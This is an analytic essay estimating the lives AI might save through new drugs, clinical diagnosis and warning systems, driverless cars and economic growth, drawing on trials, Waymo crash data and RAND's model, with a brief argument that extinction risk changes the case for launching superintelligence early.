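Suppose AI doubles the number of effective drugs that enter human trials each year from 2027. The gain depends on how many deaths a normal year's new drugs postpone. The UN projects that life expectancy will rise by 4.1 years over three decades. If death rates double with every 8 years of age, this rise implies that they fall by about 1.2% a year. With about 62 million deaths a year, each year of progress means about 740,000 fewer deaths a year. Better incomes, public health and existing treatments account for much of this decline. If new drugs account for a fifth, which is a guess, each year's batch eventually postpones about 150,000 deaths a year. Doubling the number of drugs adds a second batch of the same size every year.

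If trials and approval take eight years, the first extra drugs arrive in 2035. Uptake then takes time even in rich countries. Deucravacitinib's maker had expected the drug to be a blockbuster, but sales reached only $291 million in 2025, three years after launch, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Poor countries often wait much longer. Combination therapy transformed HIV treatment in rich countries from 1996, but large programmes in Africa began only in the 2000s.

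The example therefore assumes that a third of the postponed deaths are in countries that adopt new drugs four years after approval, and the rest are in countries that take 14 years. It also assumes that each death is postponed by ten years.

In 2039, the first extra batch postpones 50,000 deaths in the fast-adopting countries. In 2040, two batches postpone 100,000. By the end of 2040, the people saved in 2039 have each lived about 1.5 extra years, and those saved in 2040 about half a year. The total is 50,000 × 1.5 + 100,000 × 0.5 = 125,000 life-years, which is almost nothing for a world of more than 8 billion people.

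By 2060, 22 extra batches of drugs are in use in the fast-adopting countries and 12 elsewhere, and they postpone 2.3 million deaths a year. People have lived about 111 million extra years by then, or five days for each person alive today. The people whose deaths were postponed by 2060 will live another 94 million years in total after that date. Death rates in 2060 are nearly 4% lower than they would otherwise be, which raises period life expectancy by about five months. The total gain is small because most of the drugs come into wide use late in the period.

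| Assumption | Life-years by 2040 (millions) | Life-years by 2060 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.1 | 111 |
| Trials and approval take 4 years instead of 8 | 2.3 | 188 |
| All countries adopt drugs after 4 years | 0.4 | 236 |
| New drugs account for half the fall in death rates | 0.3 | 277 |
| New drugs account for a twentieth of the fall | 0.03 | 28 |
| The doubling starts in 2032 instead of 2027 | 0 | 48 |

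The length of trials matters most for the 2040 total. Halving it raises that total about 18-fold, while a five-year delay in the doubling reduces the total to zero. The most important input for 2060 is how many deaths a batch of new drugs postpones, because plausible guesses differ by a factor of ten. Uptake in poorer countries is the second most important. Getting drugs to everyone after four years would add more life-years by 2060 than halving the length of trials, and it wouldn't require better AI.

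The example probably overstates the gain by assuming that twice as many drugs do twice as much good. A second drug for the same target, as zasocitinib would be, adds less than the first. But the example also leaves out the possibility that AI finds drugs far more effective than today's. Once everyone who needed it was taking it, a single drug that cut deaths from heart disease by a tenth would postpone about 950,000 deaths a year, more than six ordinary batches of drugs combined.

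Specialised AI already designs molecules, so if the baseline includes further progress in narrower AI, most of the lives gained from new drugs should be counted in the baseline rather than credited to superintelligence.

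## Lives gained from better diagnosis and care

AI tools that help doctors diagnose and monitor patients can save lives sooner than new drugs can, because the tools mostly lead to treatments that already exist. Some American hospitals were using such tools by 2020, so a baseline with AI frozen at its December 2026 level already includes much of their benefit. Whether a more accurate diagnosis prevents a death depends on the care that follows, and few studies have tracked patients long enough to find out.

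### From diagnosis to survival

A diagnostic tool prevents deaths only if it detects something doctors would have missed, someone acts on the finding, and the treatment works. The extra tests and treatments must also do less harm than good.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI finds 1,000 extra cases of a dangerous disease. If doctors act on 600 of them and treatment saves one in ten of those patients, 60 lives are saved. If false alarms lead to procedures that kill 10 people, the net gain is 50 lives, or one for every 20 extra diagnoses. Getting doctors to act on all 1,000 cases would raise the net gain to 90 lives without any improvement in the AI.

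Earlier diagnosis can improve survival statistics even when nobody lives longer, an effect called lead-time bias. For example, a woman whose cancer is diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and kills her at 70 survives three years after diagnosis. If a scan had found it at 63 and treatment had made no difference, she would have survived seven years after diagnosis but still died at 70.

Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease that would never have caused harm. If 40 of 100 people with a dangerous cancer die within five years, the five-year survival rate is 60%. If a more sensitive test also finds harmless tumours in 100 other people, the rate rises to 80%, although the same 40 people die. Some of the people with harmless tumours will have surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need. To avoid relying on misleading survival rates, researchers can randomly assign people to screening with or without the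 new tool and count deaths in each whole group, including people who never receive a diagnosis.

### Accuracy on test cases

The most impressive accuracy figures come from simulations, which provide the least direct evidence about deaths. In one such study, published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft researchers tested MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It asks questions and orders tests, while several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and challenge one another.

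On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists, but specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard. The journal's cases are also unusual, and most people die of common diseases that doctors know how to recognise. So the emergency cases are a better guide to how many lives such a system might save. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

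Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, and it correctly suspected lupus in one patient with heart inflammation. These patients had already been treated, so the model's answers could not affect their care.

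An accurate AI does not necessarily make doctors more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Newer models are much better, but they can help only if doctors know when to accept their advice.

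### Breast cancer screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped radiologists spot cancers. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. That reduction could matter more than accuracy in countries with few radiologists.

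The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women compared with 93. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than screening without AI.

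These figures also give a rough idea of how much overdiagnosis there could be. They imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, there were therefore 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 would either have been found at a later screening anyway or never have caused harm. If later rounds find correspondingly fewer cancers in the AI group, most of the extra ones were early detections; otherwise, many were probably overdiagnosed.

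Even if most of the extra cancers were early detections, AI would save few lives. If earlier treatment saved one in 20 of the women who had them, AI would prevent about one death for every 14,000 women screened, or about four among the 53,000 women in the AI group. That is far too few for the trial to detect.

### Trials that count deaths

Until 2024 there was almost no direct evidence on how medical AI affects deaths. The cardiologist Eric Topol reports in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by then had been designed mainly to measure deaths.

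The first to do so was a Taiwanese trial with 15,965 hospital patients. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used AI to analyze each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimate their risk of dying. For half the patients, the system warned the doctor if the risk was high. The warning gave no diagnosis and recommended no treatment. It was only a prompt to attend to the patient intensively, according to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*.

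Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference is seven deaths per 1,000 patients, but the 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so the true number could range from almost none to 13. The alerts mainly benefited patients with high-risk recordings, who received more intensive care. In that group, heart deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which is probably a difference of fewer than 20 deaths. Most of the overall reduction must therefore have come from other causes of death, and the researchers don't fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. Several of the researchers may profit from sales of the system.

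A later Taiwanese trial of a related alert found no such benefit. Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, used AI to identify patients whose hearts pump weakly. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the alert and 1.1% without it, but deaths within 30 days were about the same (4.3% and 4.5%). Taj and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed its main outcome. The trial also tested a different alert and followed patients for a shorter time, so it doesn't refute the earlier result.

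The largest reduction in deaths in a randomised trial came from CONCERN, an American system that uses nurses' record-keeping to predict which patients will deteriorate. Nurses check patients more often and write more notes when they are worried, sometimes before vital signs change. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or not. Over about 61,000 hospital stays, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower in units with the system.

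This result may overstate the benefit, because the analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event. If a patient was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there, the death was not counted, and unexpected transfers were 25% more common with CONCERN. The adjusted figures imply about 100 extra transfers and 100 fewer deaths, so the counting rule could explain the whole reduction only if nearly all of those extra patients died, which is unlikely. The trial also excluded patients who, before any such event, had chosen not to be resuscitated. If the warnings led to earlier conversations about end-of-life care, some deaths would not have been counted for this reason.

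### Sepsis alerts and other hospital warnings

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems well suited to AI because quick treatment matters and the early signs are easy to miss. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system, it caught only 33% of cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. That is about seven false alarms for every correct alert, and staff who get that many soon start to ignore the alerts.

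Later systems have done better, but the evidence that they prevent deaths comes from studies without random assignment. The table shows two systems that warn of sepsis and two that warn of any deterioration. The figures for the first three come from Taj and colleagues, and those for the last come from *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026).

| System | Comparison | Reported change in deaths | Another possible explanation |
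|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor, 19 hospitals | Hospitals using it and hospitals still waiting for it | 16% lower risk within 30 days | The first hospitals to get it may have been better run |
| TREWS (sepsis), 5 hospitals | Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours and other patients with alerts | 3.3 percentage points lower | Staff may respond faster to clear cases or when less busy |
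| COMPOSER (sepsis), 2 emergency departments | Deaths after its introduction and deaths expected from earlier trends | 1.9 percentage points lower | Other improvements in care at the same time |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 11 hospitals | High-risk patients before and after its introduction | From 23.1% to 18.6% | Other improvements in care, or less severely ill patients |

In the last study, the odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for patients' risk and by 18% after. Part of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between the patients, and any unmeasured differences would still affect the adjusted figure.

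Research on an older warning score that doesn't use AI gives another reason for caution. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026), a systematic review, found signs of fewer deaths overall in studies that compared hospitals before and after they adopted the score, but the randomised trial showed no improvement.

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts show faster treatment. In a Thai hospital, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour when staff had an AI alert, compared with 60% when they had a conventional one. In an American trial, an alert sent to doctors and pharmacists cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days, compared with 22.5), but with only 598 patients the trial was too small to measure the effect on deaths reliably.

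How staff respond to the alerts matters as much as the alerts' accuracy. Only about a fifth of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, but each nurse received fewer than two a month. Even so, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse responded by planning to notify a doctor immediately.

### Primary care in Kenya

AI could in principle save more lives in countries with few doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. About 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system, so access to a clinic is often not the main problem. These figures come from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

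The best-studied example is AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's models that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to support clinical officers, who have three years of training and often work without a doctor. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

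Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. These results measure the quality of clinicians' decisions. The next study looked at whether patients did better.

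Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent a few failures per 1,000 patients, or none. Only six patients died, and the researchers say a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions.

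Much of the potential benefit was lost after detection. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in 57%. Treatment rates were also low, with or without AI. Of 285 adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 59 started treatment. Some of the others may have started later, but better diagnosis can't prevent many strokes if four in five patients leave without medicine.

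The trial may understate what AI could do elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so there was less room for improvement than in a typical clinic, and the trial used GPT-4o, now an old model. The tool is also cheap, with model fees of about four US cents per patient. If it prevented only one death in 100,000 visits, the fees would be $4,000 per death averted.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

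Skill loss affects patients mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors find adenomas in 34% of patients when they use AI, and that their rate without it has fallen from 28% to 22%. If they use AI in a share u of procedures, their average detection rate is 34u + 22(1 − u), which is higher than the original 28% only if u is above one half. A hospital that uses AI for every patient would find adenomas in more patients than before, but one where the system often fails could find them in fewer. A trial in which doctors have only just started using AI would not measure this loss of skill.

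### From a trial result to life-years

The Taiwanese heart-alert trial can illustrate how to convert a trial result into life-years. Suppose a country of 50 million people treats 4 million hospital patients a year like those in the trial. With seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, the alert would postpone 28,000 deaths a year. The trial patients' average age was 61, according to the conference abstract *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*. In the American life table, people that age have about 23 years left, so the gain would be 644,000 life-years for each year of use.

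Several of these assumptions are too generous. Each row of the table replaces one more of them with a guessed figure and keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Assumption | Life-years gained per year of use | Average per person in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result applied directly | 644,000 | 4.7 days |
| The patients saved are 75 on average, not 61 | 350,000 | 2.6 days |
| They are seriously ill and live 5 more years instead of 12.5 | 140,000 | 1 day |
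| The true effect is half as large as in the trial | 70,000 | 12 hours |
| Only half the patients are in hospitals that act on the alerts | 35,000 | 6 hours |

The first estimate is about 18 times the last. The largest correction is for the patients' poor health, which cause-deletion estimates also ignore. The trial followed patients for only 90 days, so some of the deaths it counts as averted may have happened a few weeks later. Counting hospital stays instead of patients would inflate the total further, since many people go into hospital more than once a year.

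Over an 80-year life, the first estimate amounts to about one extra year per person and the last to about 20 days. A one-year gain from one type of alert is not believable, because eliminating ischaemic heart disease would add just under two years to average lifespan worldwide.

Adding up the results of separate trials would also exaggerate the gain. Heart alerts, sepsis alerts and systems like CONCERN often identify the same very sick patients, so the total would count some prevented deaths more than once.

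## Lives gained from fewer accidents

Driverless cars give the best evidence on whether AI can prevent accidental deaths, because they have covered hundreds of millions of miles. In the cities where they operate, they cause far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers do. But ending every road death in the world would add only about five months to life expectancy at birth.

### Road deaths and the most that AI could add

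About 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, almost entirely without driverless cars, so the baseline should include some further progress.

Road crashes mostly kill people who had decades left to live. Crashes are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, and two-thirds of the victims are between 18 and 59, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). About 92% of the deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries. More than half of the victims are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

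The world has 8.3 billion people and 1.16 million road deaths a year, so the yearly risk is about 14 in 100,000. Over a life of 73.8 years, the chance of dying in a road crash is about 1%. If the risk is roughly the same at every age, each victim loses about 40 years on average. Ending road deaths would add 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years to life expectancy at birth, or about five months.

Road crashes cause 1.9% of all deaths. A cause-deletion estimate that used this share would put the gain in life expectancy from eliminating them at nine months, which is too high because the world's population is young. Many people are at ages when road crashes are a leading cause of death, and relatively few are at ages when most people die of disease. Adults would gain less than newborns. A 30-year-old with 48 years left has about a 0.7% chance of dying in a road crash and would lose about 26 years on average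 if that happened, so eliminating the risk would add about two months.

Driverless cars could achieve only part of this. If they prevented 80% of road deaths in rich countries and none elsewhere, average life expectancy at birth worldwide would rise by about ten days. Motorcyclists account for nearly a third of road deaths, and a driverless car helps them only if it replaces their motorcycle or the car that would have hit them.

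Drowning, fires and accidents at work each kill far fewer people than road traffic, and AI has no comparable safety record in any of them. If together they killed as many people as road crashes, at similar ages, ending them would add about another five months to life expectancy. Many deaths at work happen in road crashes, so adding separate estimates would count some lives twice.

### Waymo's safety record

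Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. As of December 2025, Waymo was the only company that had published enough data for a rigorous comparison with human drivers, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and three other Waymo employees.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below come from Waymo, and the numbers of crashes are rounded estimates based on those rates.

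| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 440 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |

The top row is based on only about three crashes, so the true reduction in deaths and serious injuries could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

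The size of the benefit depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. In many of the 88, a human driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind, and better software in the Waymo car can do little to prevent that.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

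A more independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the official reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars. They judged that only 22% were crashes a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The researchers still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, since American law doesn't require companies to report mileage.

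### Problems with the comparison

Robotaxi companies have had to report even minor contact with another vehicle, while human drivers often report nothing. American police have no record of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that cause injury. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for unreported injury crashes, but not for unreported crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. Teoh and colleagues instead exclude minor robotaxi crashes.

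The human crash rate also depends on where people drive. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the adjustment for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. Waymo estimates a 90% reduction for the city, and Teoh and colleagues estimate about 76%. Across all cities, the two methods give almost the same reduction, 82% and 81%, because Teoh and colleagues also count fewer of Waymo's crashes.

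Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities get almost no snow. In the independent study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The record therefore gives little information about fast rural roads.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle. This is a real benefit if the same number of trips puts fewer people at risk, but robotaxis also drive extra miles between passengers. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

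The average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and reckless ones. It is the right comparison for estimating lives saved, since those drivers are on the road now. Someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive sober might care more about how the robotaxi compares with an attentive driver, but nobody has good data on how many miles attentive people drive.

### Why deaths are harder to measure

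Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that researchers can detect a large reduction in a fleet's injuries long before they can detect one in its deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a fleet has to drive far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

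n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

If F is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. The same calculation for injuries gives only about 4 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

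Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses the average death rate for all American roads. The company doesn't publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful test. The roughly three crashes in the top row of the table would include any deaths for which Waymo could get the police reports.

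Teoh and colleagues found no reported fatal crashes of driverless or supervised test cars between July 2021 and December 2024. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars drove. Even if Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes, so a fleet could have no more than one to be clearly safer than they are.

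Because serious injuries fell by a large amount, deaths are likely to fall too, though not necessarily by as much. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence than miles on the road because it comes from a simulation written by the developer.

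The fleet is also still too small to affect national death rates. Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days when it was driving just over 4 million miles a week. At the 2024 American average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance each week would have two or three deaths a year. Even a perfect fleet of that size could therefore prevent at most two or three of the country's roughly 39,000 annual road deaths.

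### Recalls and freeway failures

Waymo's recent problems have mostly been on freeways, which its safety comparison leaves out. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and closed ramps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11 after three of the company's cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt. At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

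A crash in Phoenix in November also happened too late to be included in the published data. It involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026). Police were still investigating the cause when Wong reported the crash.

Unlike one person's bad driving, a software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once. Even a fleet that has had few crashes per mile so far could therefore develop a new fault that causes many crashes in a short time. However, engineers can correct the whole fleet with one update.

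### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND compared allowing sales of driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model projects American road deaths based on how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become.

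RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the model with two of its 500 scenarios.

| | Launch when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Over 15 years, the earlier launch saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, it did so in all of them over 30 years, though in some the difference was small.

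Launching driverless cars early saves more lives mainly because much safer cars become common sooner. The first, slightly safer cars prevent few deaths. As a rough calculation, if driverless cars cover 10% of miles and are 10% safer, they prevent 1% of road deaths, or about 390 a year at the 2024 American total. If they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they prevent 72%, or about 28,000 a year.

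The result therefore depends on an early launch leading to early adoption. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and cause more deaths than waiting would. Something like this has happened to individual companies. Uber's programme shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Kalra suggested a safety standard between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. Her spouse was president of a self-driving start-up at the time, though RAND says he had no influence on the work.

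The model also assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Waiting could lead to few extra deaths if they improved quickly without widespread use, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible. Waymo's record since then makes it more plausible. The company achieved an 82% reduction in injury crashes with a few thousand cars, although only in selected cities and with remote staff to help in difficult situations. Even when the model assumed quick improvement without widespread use, waiting came close to saving as many lives as an early launch in the long-term scenarios, but never saved more.

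### Why the argument doesn't carry over to extinction

Kalra and Groves's argument works for risks that kill a few people at a time. Airbags, an earlier example, had killed an estimated 320 Americans by 2009, and engineers redesigned them to reduce the danger. By 2017 frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives, according to the figures Scanlon and colleagues cite. Society could learn from the early airbag deaths, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

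In RAND's model, launching driverless cars early also never raises the total risk per mile. Each car replaces a slightly more dangerous human driver, so it saves lives on average from the first day. Superintelligence would meet the same condition only if it removed more extinction risk than it created. If it added to the total, a slightly safer design would not be enough to justify an early launch, because without the launch the world would not yet face that danger.

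Even a tiny chance of a much larger disaster changes the result. Suppose that launching driverless cars early would save the 520,000 lives in RAND's example but also carry a risk of killing all 8.3 billion people, and that waiting would remove this risk. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved if the risk were 520,000 / 8.3 billion, or about 1 in 16,000. No amount of test driving could rule out a risk that small in advance, and RAND's model doesn't include it. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* points out that the model leaves out even a mass attack by hackers.

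The argument does carry over in part, because deaths during a delay are still a reason not to wait. The number of deaths that a delay fails to prevent could be far larger for superintelligence than for cars, since road crashes account for fewer than 2% of all deaths. The break-even risk would then be higher than 1 in 16,000, but it would depend on how many deaths superintelligence could prevent and how much safer a delay would make it.

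## Effects on mortality through income, jobs and pollution

AI could also change death rates through the economy. Faster growth would let households and governments spend more on food, housing and health care. But some workers would lose their jobs, and the power plants that supply data centres would pollute the air. At the growth rates economists now expect, each of these effects would probably change average lifespan in rich countries by less than a year. People in poor countries could gain more.

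### Income and life expectancy

People live longer in richer countries, but life expectancy rises less with each extra dollar of income per person. The demographer Samuel Preston described this pattern in 1975, and the graph of life expectancy against national income per person is now called the Preston curve. It is steep for poor countries and nearly flat for rich ones. In a poor country, an extra $1,000 per person can pay for clean water, vaccines and enough food, which most people in rich countries already have.

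The curve may overstate how much income raises life expectancy, because better health can also raise income, and good schools or governments can raise both. Preston also found that people in the 1960s lived longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s. He credited rising incomes with only 10–25% of the world's gain in life expectancy over that period.

*Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024) calls the causal evidence on income's effect on health "limited and mixed". Lotteries provide a good test because chance decides who gets the money. Among Swedish winners, Lindahl found in 2005 that extra income improved health, but Cesarini and colleagues found in 2016 that winning had no effect on adults' death rates for up to ten years. These results come from the flat part of the curve relating income to life expectancy, and they can't show what happens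 when a whole country becomes rich enough to build sewers and clinics. Income could therefore still matter a great deal in poor countries.

As a rough example, suppose that doubling income is associated with five more years of life in a low-income country and two in a high-income one. Suppose also, as a guess, that half of this association is causal.

| | Low-income country | High-income country |
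|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,500 | $60,000 |
| Gain along the curve if income doubles | 5 years | 2 years |
| Gain if half the link is causal | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Gain from an extra $1,500 per person, half causal | 2.5 years | 13 days |

The same $1,500 adds about 70 times as much life in the poor country. AI's effect on lifespan therefore depends heavily on who receives the extra income. So far, much of it has gone to shareholders. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*). People who own a lot of shares are mostly well off already, so more money will do little to lengthen their lives.

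### How much growth AI has added

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom in data-centre spending had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The result was about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. The effect is small because companies import about three-quarters of what they buy for data centres. It also reflects extra demand, which could disappear if the boom ended. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

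Federal Reserve economists also found only small effects on productivity so far, and they think the recent pickup has older causes (Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But a broader measure of productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, grew by just 0.07%, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

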